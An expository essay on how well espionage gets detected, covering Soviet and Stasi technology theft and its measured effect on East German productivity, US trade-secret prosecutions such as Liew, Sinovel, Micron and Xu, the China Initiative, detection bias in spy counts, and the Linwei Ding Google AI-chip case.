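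After 1982 even the number of deliveries is a doubtful measure of success, because the KGB may have recorded some acts of sabotage as successful thefts. In January of that year Weiss proposed feeding Line X products that would look genuine but later fail. He writes that the CIA, the Pentagon and the FBI then planted faulty computer chips, turbines and factory plans, and that the Soviets never noticed. Weiss is not a neutral judge of the plan, since he proposed it.

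### The Stasi's database

The East German evidence is more detailed because it lists individual deliveries. The foreign intelligence branch of the Stasi, East Germany's Ministry for State Security, logged incoming material in a database called SIRA. For each item, a specialist entered the date, the source's registration number and code name, and keywords describing the contents. The scientific and technical part contains 189,725 items from 1968 to 1989, supplied by 2,968 informants.

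Most of the Stasi's informants in the West were salaried employees, typically engineers or science graduates in mid-level jobs. Half of the informants in the database delivered four or fewer items, but the average was 52 because a few delivered thousands. The most productive, code-named Froebel, worked at the East German embassy in Washington and sent 5,344 items in eight years.

The Stasi also graded its informants on a scale from "reliable" down to "questionable" and "double agent". No informant in the data has either of the two lowest grades. The Stasi may have dropped bad sources before they could deliver anything, but it seems at least as likely that it graded its own informants too generously.

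### What the thefts did for East German industry

In *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, the economists Glitz and Meyersson (2020) took the number of items from the database and looked for the benefit in production statistics, rather than relying on the Stasi's own view of its success.

They first matched the 2,000 most common keywords to 16 industries where possible. They assigned "crystal growing" to chemicals, for example, but did not assign vague words like "object" to any industry. An item could belong to several industries, and about four-fifths belonged to at least one.

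They then calculated each industry's total factor productivity in both Germanys from 1970 to 1989. This is the output an industry gets from a given amount of labour and capital, so it should rise when better technology arrives. The figures came from a later reconstruction of East German statistics, based on internal documents, which were less open to political manipulation than published ones. The gap between West and East in each industry was the thing to be explained:

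Change in the gap over the next three years = *b* × (items received in the past three years ÷ output) + other factors

A negative *b* means that the gap tended to narrow after more stolen information arrived. The other factors were each country's patenting, the initial size of the gap, lasting differences between industries, and events that affected all industries in the same year.

Most estimates of *b* were around −0.05, which means that one extra item per million euros of an industry's output was associated with a gap about 5 percent smaller three years later. Adding up such effects, Glitz and Meyersson estimated that without the spying, the ratio of East German to West German productivity would have been 13.3 percent lower at the end of the Cold War. For instance, a ratio of 30 percent would instead have been 26 percent.

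Most of this gain came from a relatively small number of high-quality items. The effect was also larger in industries already closer to the West German level, probably because their engineers could make better use of what they received. The number of stolen documents is therefore a weak measure of the damage here too.

### How solid is the estimate?

The Stasi might have sent its spies into industries that the government was already building up, in which case those industries would have improved anyway. To test this, Glitz and Meyersson looked separately at information from informants who were already active in 1970, before later plans could have influenced where the Stasi placed them. They also looked at what happened after productive informants suddenly stopped reporting. Both methods gave larger but much less certain estimates of the effect than the main method did.

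The uncertainty comes mainly from having only 16 industries. For the main estimate, chance alone would produce a link this strong in roughly 1 to 7 percent of cases, depending on the measure of productivity. For the two methods based on particular informants, the range was 9 to 32 percent. The result held in tests that accounted for trade or used machine learning to sort the items. But without the electronics industry, the effect on output per worker fell by about a third, and chance could easily explain what remained.

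Another test supports the main finding. If the Stasi had simply collected more information from West German industries that were slowing down, those industries should have lost ground to the same industries in other rich countries. Glitz and Meyersson found no such pattern in their 2017 working paper. But they also called the overall effect "quantitatively modest" in that version, so the later figure of 13.3 percent is best read as rough. It is fairly likely that the spying helped East German industry, but the size of the benefit is much less certain.

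### East German microelectronics

From the 1970s, East Germany's leaders wanted the country to become a world power in computing. About two-thirds of the items that could be matched to an industry concerned electronics and computers. By 1970, East German experts had obtained and reverse engineered more than a dozen Western computers, including the IBM 360, and by 1973 the state firm Robotron was making 80 to 100 computers a year.

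Companies could order stolen technology much as Soviet design bureaus did. In November 1986 Carl Zeiss Jena, an East German optics firm that had moved into chips, applied for documents and samples of a one-megabit memory chip. An informant called Zelter delivered manufacturing information in May 1988 and a memory chip in June, and another, Joker, obtained the chip technology that September. The Stasi had a branch office at the firm. Researchers who did not know about the thefts had praised Zeiss for its remarkable competence at innovation under socialism.

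Espionage did not bring East German electronics close to the West. The 2017 working paper by Glitz and Meyersson put the industry's productivity gap at 416 percent in 1989, but estimated that it would have been 562 percent without espionage. The historian Kristie Macrakis considers the whole program a failure, because the secrecy spying required conflicted with the openness good science needs, and because money spent on stealing technology was not available for developing it. Glitz and Meyersson agree that espionage damaged research, since industries that received more stolen information later filed fewer patents. They still consider the program a success, because productivity was higher than they would have expected without it.

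These views can be reconciled. Stolen designs can raise a country's output for years while its own engineers lose practice at inventing, so the country then needs to steal the next design too. But the large gap in 1989 is weak evidence that copying caused this dependence, since the Stasi concentrated on electronics partly because East Germany was already so far behind.

### How many thefts went unnoticed?

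Nine of the Stasi's 20 most productive informants were still delivering material in 1989, the year the Berlin Wall fell, and five of those nine had started by 1970. One of the five was Peter Alwardt, code-named Alfred, an engineer at the West German electronics firm AEG-Telefunken who supplied 890 items. If nobody noticed him while he was active, his detection delay was at least 19 years, much longer than Fuchs's. After reunification, German prosecutors brought many cases against former informants in the West, so many of these informants had probably escaped notice until East Germany collapsed, and a count of prosecutions made in 1988 would have missed them.

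The files do not show what percentage of thefts companies never discover. Many items were open publications that nobody could have reported stolen, and some informants worked at universities or embassies instead of companies. To calculate a percentage, somebody would have to separate out the real trade secrets and check what each owner knew at the time. Neither the American study nor Glitz and Meyersson set out to do this. Counterintelligence officers may also have known about some spies and chosen to watch them.

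The files make it very likely that most of the serious thefts from companies in those years never reached a court while the spying was going on. The same applies to thefts from weapons programs and other classified work, since Soviet collectors were also receiving about 10,000 classified Western documents a year.

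## Court cases and case counts on state-linked theft from firms

Criminal trials cover far fewer thefts than the Stasi's database does, but in far more detail. Investigators can seize contracts, emails and computers, and defence lawyers can question witnesses. A conviction is therefore good evidence of what somebody took and how.

A conviction is much weaker evidence of what a foreign government gained than of what the defendant did. Even for economic espionage, prosecutors have to prove that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government, but not that it did. The people who could describe how the material was used are usually abroad and never testify. An indictment is weaker evidence still, since it contains only what prosecutors hope to prove. An acquittal means they failed to prove the charge beyond reasonable doubt, which can happen even when there was a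 theft.

### DuPont's white pigment

Titanium dioxide is a white pigment used in paint, paper and the filling of Oreo cookies. DuPont was the leading producer and used a chloride process that was cheaper and cleaner than the sulfate process common in China. In the early 1990s the Chinese government tried to buy the technology, but DuPont wanted $75 million for a licence, according to the appeal court's opinion in *United States v. Liew* (Owens, 2017). The government chose a process from the former Soviet Union instead.

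Walter Liew, an electrical engineer in California, later offered China the DuPont process. Senior Chinese officials had thanked him at a 1991 banquet for being a "patriotic overseas Chinese", and he afterwards received a list of important projects that included chloride production. He hired two retired DuPont engineers, Robert Maegerle and Tim Spitler, who had promised in writing to keep the company's secrets. The stolen material included a plant drawing, a flow sheet, a report on a computer model and the basic data for designing a new factory.

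Liew's customer was the Pangang Group, a state-owned steelmaker. It signed a $6.18 million contract with him in 2005 and a $17.8 million one in 2009, for a factory in Chongqing. Two consulting firms that Pangang hired to review the project warned its managers in writing in 2009 that the technology came from DuPont and advised the company to consult a lawyer, but the work continued.

DuPont first learned in 2009 that Liew's company might be using DuPont's information. In August 2010 an anonymous letter accused Liew and one of his employees of selling DuPont technology to China. DuPont investigated and sued in April 2011, and the FBI opened a criminal investigation. If the theft began around the time of the 2005 contract, DuPont took about four years to notice. Prosecutors alleged that Liew's contracts with Pangang went back to 1998, and if the theft began then, DuPont took about eleven years.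 Better monitoring of staff might not have helped, since Maegerle had retired from DuPont in 1991.

It is unclear how much China gained. Prosecutors alleged that a Chinese factory already in operation had been designed from a confidential DuPont manual, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California man sentenced to 15 years for corporate spying on DuPont* (2014). But Owens wrote three years later that plants in China still used the sulfate process. Pangang's contracts with Liew were worth about $28 million, well under half of what DuPont had asked for a licence. The comparison is crude because Pangang was also paying for engineering work and did not get DuPont's help. Liew wrote in his notes that even with "stolen prints" a plant would fail without people experienced in starting and maintaining one.

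In March 2014 a jury convicted Liew of economic espionage and trade secret theft, among other crimes, and a judge sentenced him to 15 years in prison. The appeal court upheld the espionage and theft convictions in 2017 but reversed two others, for obstruction and witness tampering. It also ordered the trial court to check whether FBI notes of interviews with Spitler, who died before the trial, would have helped the defence.

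The prosecution of Pangang itself took much longer and failed. Prosecutors charged the company in 2012, making it the first business owned by the Chinese government to face charges under the Economic Espionage Act, according to the law firm Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case* (2026). They could not at first deliver a valid summons because Pangang had no American address, and the federal courts changed their rules in 2016 partly because of this case. Pangang then claimed immunity as part of a foreign state and lost twice on appeal. The trial started on 7 July 2026, and six days later the Justice Department permanently dropped the charges without giving a reason.

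Prosecutors almost never abandon a case after presenting evidence, former federal prosecutors said in the Daily Journal's *DOJ's midtrial exit from Pangang case raises questions, former prosecutors say* (2026). The Justice Department had recently handed over FBI interview notes that it had said did not exist. David Ryan, a lawyer quoted in Munger, Tolles & Olson's *David Ryan Quoted in MLex on DOJ’s Midtrial Dismissal* (2026), called this a significant mistake but warned against assuming that it caused the dismissal. The evidence was also old, and much of it concerned events in China. No jury decided whether Pangang was guilty, so the dismissal does not clear the company or undo the findings against Liew.

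### American Superconductor and its largest customer

American Superconductor, now called AMSC, made the electronic controls for wind turbines built by the Chinese company Sinovel. Sinovel accounted for about three-quarters of AMSC's revenue. It stole the source code for the software that regulated the flow of electricity from a turbine to the grid.

Sinovel got the code from Dejan Karabasevic, who ran a department at AMSC's Austrian subsidiary and was unhappy with how the company treated him. Sinovel promised him a contract worth more than $1.5 million, and on 7 March 2011 he downloaded the code from an AMSC computer in Wisconsin, according to the US Department of Justice's *Court Imposes Maximum Fine on Sinovel Wind Group*.

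AMSC noticed the theft quickly because the buyer of the stolen code was also its main customer. Sinovel began refusing shipments that March, and by June AMSC had discovered that Sinovel was using the code, AMSC (2013) reported. A thief who had kept buying from AMSC while studying the code might have gone unnoticed for much longer. The software was encrypted, and AMSC's managers doubted that Sinovel could have cracked it. They looked for employees with the access, motive and skill to leak it, and then compared those employees' travel to China. Only one name remained, the chief executive said in GBH's *It was a company with a lot of promise* (2018). Investigators later found the stolen software in Sinovel turbines in Massachusetts, less than 40 miles from AMSC's headquarters.

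Sinovel was the clearest beneficiary. It had agreed to buy more than $800 million of products and services from AMSC, and with the code it could use cheaper components instead. The Chinese government owned part of Sinovel, but prosecutors did not charge the company with economic espionage.

An Austrian court jailed Karabasevic after he confessed. In January 2018 an American jury convicted Sinovel of trade secret theft and wire fraud, rejecting its argument that AMSC had not protected the code properly. The judge put AMSC's losses at more than $550 million. The court fined Sinovel $1.5 million, the legal maximum, and Sinovel paid or agreed to pay AMSC $57.5 million, about a tenth of AMSC's losses. Those losses are a poor measure of Sinovel's gain, because many of them came from Sinovel cancelling its orders.

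### Micron's memory chips

The American company Micron makes DRAM, the main working memory in computers. In 2015 and 2016, several employees of its Taiwanese subsidiary moved to United Microelectronics Corporation (UMC), a Taiwanese manufacturer that did not make DRAM. UMC had agreed to develop DRAM technology for Fujian Jinhua, a Chinese state-owned company.

UMC admitted in a guilty plea that two of these employees brought confidential Micron files with them. UMC's IT staff found some of the files on an employee's computer. Stephen Chen, the former Micron manager in charge of the project, then approved two laptops off UMC's network so engineers could use the files without further detection. One engineer used a Micron file to adjust UMC's design rules for the memory. When Taiwanese authorities searched UMC's offices in February 2017, employees tried to hide papers, USB drives and a laptop.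 These details come from the US Department of Justice's *Taiwan Company Pleads Guilty to Trade Secret Theft in Criminal Case*. The search came less than two years after the first engineer had left Micron.

Fujian Jinhua stood to gain a memory technology without developing it, and Chen became its president in the month of the raids. These facts suggest, but do not prove, that Jinhua knew about the files or received them. UMC pleaded guilty in 2020, paid a $60 million fine and agreed to help prosecute Jinhua. Judge Maxine Chesney acquitted Jinhua in February 2024 after a non-jury trial. The South China Morning Post's *Chinese chip maker cleared of spying charges* reported that she concluded prosecutors had not proved Jinhua misappropriated Micron's data. The court record therefore establishes that somebody stole Micron's secrets for a project paid for by a Chinese state company, but not that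 the company took part.

### GE Aviation and Xu Yanjun

Xu Yanjun was an officer of China's Ministry of State Security, its civilian intelligence service. He sought GE Aviation's technology for making jet engine fan blades and the casing around them from carbon-fibre composites, which are lighter than metal.

Xu worked through a university. In 2017 an engineer at GE Aviation in Ohio accepted an invitation to give a talk in Nanjing, where he met Xu, who used a false name and claimed to represent a science association. The FBI learned of the trip and questioned the engineer later that year. He agreed to cooperate, and GE helped the FBI prepare material he could safely send to Xu. Xu asked for technical information and then for a list of the files on the engineer's work laptop. He wanted to meet in Europe to copy the laptop's contents, and Belgian police arrested Xu when he arrived in April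 2018.

Belgium extradited him to the United States for trial, the first time a Chinese intelligence officer had been extradited there. In November 2021 a jury convicted him of attempting and conspiring to commit economic espionage and trade secret theft. He received a 20-year sentence, and an appeal court upheld the convictions in August 2024. Three months later the United States sent him back to China in a prisoner exchange.

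No foreign state is known to have gained anything valuable from the material GE helped prepare. The case is unusual because the FBI reached the company before a serious loss. GE had not noticed the approach to its engineer, and without the FBI it would probably have found out only after a loss, if at all.

### Why it is hard to prove that a government benefited

Courts upheld economic espionage convictions only for Liew and Xu. Xu's connection to a government was easy to prove because he worked for one. For Liew, prosecutors had evidence of his contacts with Chinese officials and his letters to a state-owned customer. Sinovel faced only theft and fraud charges, and UMC pleaded guilty to theft in a deal that dropped the espionage charges. A count of espionage convictions would therefore include Xu, who was caught in a sting, but omit the proven thefts from companies by Sinovel and UMC.

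Many thieves seem to steal mostly for money, which leaves prosecutors with little evidence of intent to help a government. Cases are harder to prove when the material passes through several companies, as it did from Micron to UMC, because each recipient can say it did not know where the material came from.

State ownership does not settle the question either. The law that gives foreign states immunity from American courts is narrower than the Economic Espionage Act because it requires the government to own a majority of the company directly. Sidley explains that Pangang failed this test because the Chinese government held its interest less directly. A company can therefore have close enough ties to a government to support an espionage charge without qualifying for immunity. Prosecutors must still prove what the thief intended or knew, which they failed to do in Ding's case.

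In November 2026 a jury convicted Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, of conspiracy to steal trade secrets, bank fraud and other crimes. The jury acquitted it of racketeering, the charge prosecutors had used to argue that stealing technology was part of how the company operated. Sisak and Neumeister (2026), in *Chinese tech giant Huawei is guilty of conspiracy to steal trade secrets*, report that Huawei will appeal. The verdict concerns the company's conduct and is not proof of an operation by the Chinese government.

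### The China Initiative

The Justice Department launched the China Initiative in November 2018 to prioritize cases of Chinese economic espionage and other threats to national security. The Micron case was the first filed under the initiative, according to the South China Morning Post. The department also counted Xu's prosecution as part of the initiative.

Over time, the initiative increasingly charged university researchers with hiding Chinese jobs or funding, rather than with stealing anything. Several of these cases collapsed:

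- Anming Hu, an engineer at the University of Tennessee, was accused of concealing a Chinese university post from NASA. The jury could not agree, and in September 2021 the judge acquitted him.
- Prosecutors dropped their case against Gang Chen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in January 2022. Energy Department officials had told them that he had not been required to disclose the ties in question.
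- A jury convicted Franklin Tao, a chemist at the University of Kansas, but the trial judge overturned three of the four convictions and an appeal court overturned the last in 2024.
- In July 2021 prosecutors dropped charges against five visiting Chinese researchers accused of hiding military ties on their visa applications.

In December 2021 *MIT Technology Review* published an analysis of 77 cases it had linked to the US Justice Department's China Initiative, with about 150 defendants. Only about a quarter of the cases included a charge under the Economic Espionage Act, and nearly 90 percent of the defendants were of Chinese heritage. The department ended the initiative in February 2022.

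The high share of Chinese defendants does not by itself prove bias. An initiative about China would be expected to find many people with ties to China, and Chinese officials do sometimes recruit by appealing to ethnicity, as they did with Liew. Comparing how often charges fail is a better test, because if prosecutors accept weaker evidence against one group, a larger share of the charges against that group should fail.

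Andrew Kim, a lawyer and legal scholar, made this comparison for a sample of Economic Espionage Act cases from 1997 to 2015, before the initiative began. He inferred defendants' ethnicity from their names. About 22 percent of those with Asian names were never proved guilty of espionage or another serious crime, versus 11 percent of the others. Convicted defendants with Chinese names received an average sentence of 25 months, compared with 11 months for those with Western names.

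This is real evidence of unequal treatment, but it has other possible explanations. Cases involving China may fail more often because the witnesses and documents are abroad, which was also a problem in the Pangang case. Courts may also give longer sentences when a theft benefits a foreign government. Kim's figures cannot fully separate these effects from prejudice, and the sample was fairly small.

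Matthew Olsen, the head of the department's National Security Division, reviewed the initiative before ending it. He said genuine security concerns had driven the cases and he had found no sign of bias in the decisions. But he acknowledged that grouping cases by country had created a harmful impression that the department held people with ties to China to a different standard. His review carries some weight because he had access to the internal files, though he was judging his own department.

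The failed cases are strong evidence that prosecutors were too ready to treat undisclosed Chinese connections as a security threat, and weaker evidence that individual prosecutors were prejudiced. Ethnicity is a very poor way to find spies. More than five million people of Chinese descent live in the United States, so even if 100 of them were spies, that would be fewer than one in 50,000. Looking for people of Chinese descent would also have missed Maegerle and Karabasevic.

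### Counts of known spies

The best-known count for classified information comes from Katherine Herbig's 2017 study for PERSEREC, a Defense Department research centre. It covered 209 Americans who committed espionage or related offences between 1947 and 2015. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, has listed 224 reported incidents of Chinese spying in the United States from 2000 to early 2023. The largest figure comes from Christopher Wray, then the FBI's director, who said in January 2022 that the bureau had more than 2,000 open investigations into Chinese attempts to steal information or technology.

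| Source | Number | What it counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| PERSEREC | 209 | American spies, 1947–2015 | Foreign nationals, hackers, undiscovered spies |
| CSIS | 224 | Reported incidents of Chinese espionage, 2000–2023 | Other countries, most company lawsuits, unreported thefts |
| FBI | More than 2,000 | Investigations open in January 2022 | Closed investigations and thefts nobody has noticed |

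Dividing one of these numbers by another would not give a valid comparison of the two regimes. PERSEREC counts people, many of whom took military plans or intelligence secrets rather than weapons designs. Fuchs would not qualify even if the study began earlier, because he was not American. CSIS counts incidents, and may list one hacking campaign against dozens of companies as a single entry.

The CSIS list covers espionage against both weapons programs and companies. Of the incidents in which CSIS could identify the spies and their aims, 54 percent were attempts to get commercial technology and 29 percent were attempts to get military technology. This is consistent with companies losing more secrets, but military technology is not always classified, and there are many more companies than weapons programs. The government may also not disclose thefts of classified information. CSIS excluded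 more than 1,200 lawsuits in which American companies accused Chinese ones of intellectual property theft, so its share for commercial theft could easily be too low.

The FBI's figure counts investigations based on suspicion, so quoting it as a number of thefts would be misleading. Wray said the bureau was opening a new China-related counterintelligence case about every 12 hours, or roughly 730 a year. In 2020 he had said every 10 hours, or about 880 a year. At those rates, the bureau would have opened 2,200 to 2,600 cases in the three years that *MIT Technology Review* examined, about 30 times the 77 prosecutions it found. Many suspects are presumably innocent, but some investigations take years and others end with a warning to a company or the expulsion of a diplomat, so the gap does not show how many investigations were mistaken.

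Even convictions for economic espionage are easy to miscount. The Washington Examiner's *California man sentenced to 15 years for espionage* reported that by 2014 about 20 defendants had pleaded guilty to economic espionage charges before trial. It also described Maegerle as convicted of economic espionage, but the US Department of Justice's *Two Individuals and Company Found Guilty of Conspiracy to Sell Trade Secrets* lists only theft and obstruction convictions for him. If the article used the term as loosely for the guilty pleas, the number of economic espionage convictions was smaller than it reported.

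### How detection bias can hide the difference

Even a perfect count of known cases would mislead if one regime detects more of its thefts than the other. This is detection bias, the distortion that arises because only discovered spies can be counted. The number of known cases is the number of thefts multiplied by the share that somebody detects. In this invented example, two very different records look the same:

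| | Regime A | Regime B |
|---|---|---|
| Actual thefts | 20 | 100 |
| Share detected | 50% | 10% |
| Known cases | 10 | 10 |
| Undetected thefts | 10 | 90 |

Regime B has lost five times as many secrets as Regime A, but a count of court cases would show no difference between them. Suppose Regime B then hires better investigators and detects 20 percent of thefts, up from 10 percent. Its known cases double to 20, and it now looks worse than Regime A, although it has become better at catching spies and no more secrets are being stolen. A rise in Chinese espionage cases after 2018 could likewise reflect more theft, more investigators, or both.

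Comparing theft counts also requires knowing the number of targets. Suppose Regime A protects 100 weapons programs and has suffered 20 thefts, while Regime B protects 10,000 companies and has suffered 100. Regime B has more thefts in total, but its rate is one per 100 companies, so a typical company in it is less likely to be robbed than a weapons program in Regime A. Some of those companies may have nothing a foreign state wants, so a fair comparison would include only organisations that spies had a reason to target.

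To correct for detection bias, researchers need a list of thefts that does not depend on the victims noticing them. The Soviet and East German files on theft from companies come closest, but nobody has worked out what share of those thefts the companies had discovered. For the Manhattan Project, a rough estimate is possible. By the end of 1945, security services had identified only one of the seven spies in the earlier table of detection delays, Nunn May. Adding Clarence Hiskey, whom the Army had already removed from the project, makes two out of eight, or 25 percent. The true share was probably lower, since some of the project's spies may still be unknown.

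## The Google engineer's trial for stealing AI trade secrets

In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, a senior FBI official called Linwei Ding's conviction on 29 January 2026 the first for economic espionage involving AI. The trial judge later upheld only the theft verdicts, so the case is good evidence of how an insider can take secrets from an AI company, but much weaker evidence of what foreign governments do.

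Most details of the copying come from the prosecution's allegations in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025). The jury accepted that Ding had stolen trade secrets, but it did not have to agree with every date and detail. Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent* (2026) reported that his lawyers focused at trial on what he had meant to do with the documents.

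### How Ding copied the files

Ding started work at Google in May 2019. He helped write the software that runs the company's supercomputing data centres, including software that makes graphics processing units (GPUs), chips widely used to train AI models, work efficiently. Like classified programs, Google restricted its most sensitive files to employees who needed them, but Ding had access because his job gave him a reason to read them.

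On 21 May 2022 Ding began uploading confidential material to a personal Google Cloud account. He copied text from Google's documents into the Notes application on his company laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them. Google monitored and logged certain transfers out of its network, but prosecutors alleged that copying the text this way helped Ding avoid immediate detection. The likely reason is that a PDF made from pasted notes lacks the labels and file history that could mark the original as confidential.

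About three weeks after the first upload, the chief executive of Beijing Rongshu Lianzhi Technology sent Ding emails about a job. The young company planned to make software to speed up machine learning on GPUs, and it offered to make him chief technology officer for 100,000 yuan a month (about $14,800), plus a bonus and shares. Ding, who never told Google about the company, went to China in late October 2022 and stayed for nearly five months, meeting investors to help Rongshu raise money.

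By the end of May 2023 Ding had founded a company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology. It proposed to make software that manages large groups of AI chips, which was close to his work at Google. He applied to MiraclePlus, a Chinese investment firm that runs a training program for start-ups, and it later agreed to invest in Zhisuan for a 7 percent stake. On 24 November he pitched Zhisuan to investors in Beijing, according to The Wire China's *The Moonlighter* (2026).

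Ding was open about where his expertise came from. Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* reports that he told investors he was one of ten people in the world who could replicate Google's AI supercomputers. A document he sent to his company's chat group described Google's platform of ten thousand chips and added, "we just need to replicate and upgrade it".

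### How Google found out

Google first caught Ding because of a later set of uploads. Around 2 December 2023, while he was in China, he sent more files to a second personal account. A Google investigator questioned him on 8 December. Ding said he wanted a record of his own work and had no plans to leave. He signed a statement saying he had searched his devices and accounts and permanently deleted any non-public information from his job. He did not mention the more than 1,000 files in his other account.

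Later that month he downloaded the stolen trade secrets to his personal computer. The Justice Department says he did this less than two weeks before he resigned on 26 December, so it must have been after he signed the statement. He had also booked a one-way flight to Beijing for 7 January.

Around 29 December, Google learned that Ding had appeared in Beijing as chief executive of Zhisuan. The indictment does not explain how the company found out. Google cut off his network access, locked his laptop remotely and found the earlier uploads in his network history. Camera footage showed another employee scanning Ding's badge at his office on 4, 6 and 8 December, while Ding was in China. The employee told Google that Ding had asked for this. FBI agents searched Ding's home on 6 January, the day before his flight.

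Detection took 587 days, or just over 19 months, from 21 May 2022 to 29 December 2023. That was much faster than the seven or eight years it took to identify Klaus Fuchs, but Google still discovered the main theft almost eight months after Ding had finished it. The delay might have been much longer if he had not pitched his company on stage.

| Google's control | What happened |
|---|---|
| Restricting sensitive files to staff who needed them | Ding's job gave him access |
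| Monitoring transfers out of the network | Google missed more than 1,000 files in 2022–23 but noticed the uploads of December 2023 within about six days |
| Limiting network access from China | Ding still managed to upload files from there in December 2023 |
| Banning outside work that competes with Google | Ding became involved with two Chinese companies without telling Google |
| Comparing badge scans with login locations | A colleague scanned Ding's badge while he was abroad |
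| Logging network activity | The logs recorded the uploads, but nobody noticed them until 29 December 2023 |
| Cameras at entrances | The footage exposed the false badge scans afterwards |

The controls were more useful for reconstructing the theft than for preventing it. Google's most avoidable mistake was probably accepting Ding's statement on 8 December. If it had searched his network history that day instead of three weeks later, it would probably have found the earlier uploads before he moved the files to his own computer.

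### What the files described

Prosecutors sorted the trade secrets into seven categories. Three concerned the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), a chip Google designs for training and running AI models. They covered the chip's main components, the machines and systems Google builds from it, and the software that lets thousands of TPUs work together. Two covered the machines and software Google uses to connect GPUs, which it buys from another company. The last two concerned the SmartNIC, a custom network card that moves data quickly between machines. Reuters reported that Google intended some of the chip designs to give it an edge over Amazon and Microsoft and make it less dependent on the chipmaker Nvidia.

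None of the seven categories covered training data or model weights, the numbers set during training that make up a trained AI model. A company with suitable computers could have run Google's model almost immediately if it had the stolen weights, but with the documents in this case it would still have needed to make or buy thousands of advanced chips and build a data centre around them. American export restrictions limit China's access to such chips, so they might have delayed Ding much as a shortage of plutonium delayed the Soviet bomb. The files that prosecutors left out of the charges may have covered other subjects, because Ding's job also gave him access to information about Google's AI models.

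News reports of the case give very different figures for how much he took, mainly because the figures count different things.

| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| More than 500 files | Confidential files he had uploaded, in the prosecution's earlier account |
| More than 1,000 files | Confidential files he had uploaded, in the 2025 indictment |
| 1,255 documents, about 14,000 pages | Everything prosecutors eventually said he had transferred |
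| 105 documents | Those that prosecutors said contained trade secrets |
| More than 2,000 pages | Confidential material containing trade secrets, in the Justice Department's announcement of the verdict |
| 112 trade secrets | Those that prosecutors tried to prove |
| 15 trade secrets | Those that the jury found proved |

Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) gives the first figure. Courthouse News' *Former Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets* gives the total of 1,255 documents and the 105 at the centre of the trial. The 2,000 pages are probably from those 105 documents. If so, they averaged about 19 pages each, compared with 11 for all the documents Ding took. There were more alleged secrets than documents, so some documents presumably contained more than one.

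The last two rows come from a defence motion quoted in MLex's *Former Google AI engineer Ding seeks new trial* (2026). According to the motion, the jury found 97 of the 112 alleged secrets not proved. The jury still convicted Ding on every count, because each count covered a category of secrets and the prosecution did not have to prove every secret in it. The proven theft is therefore much smaller than 14,000 pages, but a document can be useful to a competitor even if prosecutors cannot prove that it was a trade secret.

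### From four charges to fourteen

FBI agents arrested Ding in March 2024, and prosecutors charged him with four counts of trade secret theft. In February 2025 a grand jury returned a new indictment with seven counts of theft and seven of economic espionage, one count of each for every category of secrets, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment Charges Chinese National*. The espionage counts required prosecutors to prove that Ding intended or knew that the thefts would benefit China's government.

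Ding asked Judge Vince Chhabria to dismiss the espionage counts because no foreign government had sponsored or coordinated the theft. The judge refused because section 1831 does not require such sponsorship or coordination, Courthouse News reported.

In April 2025 Chhabria said he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought the case if it had involved a different country, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*. Critics of the China Initiative had raised similar concerns about unequal treatment. Two months later, Law360 reported, Chhabria called the theory that Ding was trying to benefit China rather than himself "dubious" but let it go to trial. Ding's lawyers later argued that prosecutors had improperly kept people of Chinese descent off the jury, and Chhabria rejected that claim in June 2026.

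The trial lasted 11 days. One of Ding's lawyers told jurors that they were not there to decide whether he had been a bad employee, because that is not a crime. Another argued that for months Ding had apparently intended to do things he never did. The jurors took three hours to convict him on all 14 counts, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). They had over 100 alleged secrets to consider, so they cannot have spent long on each. They rejected most of them, however, so they did not simply accept the prosecution's claims.

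### Why the judge overturned the espionage verdicts

A judge can overturn a guilty verdict if no rational jury could have found the charge proved beyond reasonable doubt. To defend the espionage verdicts, prosecutors relied mainly on what Ding had written and planned in late 2023:

- A presentation he sent to employees in November, which also went to potential investors, cited Chinese government policies that encouraged AI development.
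- In December he prepared an application to a Shanghai talent program. Chinese authorities use such programs to attract people who have done research abroad, offering them salaries, research money or laboratory space. Ding wrote that his product would help give China "computing power infrastructure capabilities that are on par with the international level".
- A company memo from the same month listed government agencies and universities among the customers Zhisuan hoped to serve.
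- Prosecutors also presented evidence that he planned to help two state-controlled organisations by working on an AI supercomputer and custom machine learning chips.

This is fairly good evidence that Ding wanted business from the Chinese state by the end of 2023, but he had copied nearly all the files earlier.

| Date | Copying | Dealings in China |
|---|---|---|
| May 2022 | First uploads | None known |
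| June 2022 | Uploads continue | Rongshu offers him a job |
| October 2022 – March 2023 | Uploads continue periodically | He stays in China and helps raise money for Rongshu |
| May 2023 | Main uploads end | He is running Zhisuan by the end of the month |
| September – October 2023 | None known | Earliest evidence of plans to work with state-controlled organisations |
| November 2023 | None known | He cites national policies and pitches to investors |
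| December 2023 | A few more uploads, and the download to his own computer | He prepares the talent program application |

Chhabria told prosecutors at a June 2026 hearing that he could hardly infer what Ding had intended in April from what Ding did in September or October, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. Prosecutor Casey Boome replied that a reasonable jury could conclude that Ding had already thought of working with state organisations in May 2022. At an earlier hearing, she had argued that it would be "remarkable" to rule that no rational juror could think Ding had planned his later actions months in advance. Chhabria considered that inference "too great a leap".

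Prosecutors could have avoided the timing problem by showing that the December 2023 download was a theft, because by then they had plenty of evidence of Ding's plans. They first argued that the uploads and the download were separate instances of the same crime, and later called them different means of committing it. Chhabria doubted that a person could steal the same information twice by "moving the stuff he already stole to a different medium". He told prosecutors they had never argued to the jury that the download was theft. Ding's lawyer Grant Fondo said prosecutors could have fixed this at trial with a few sentences.

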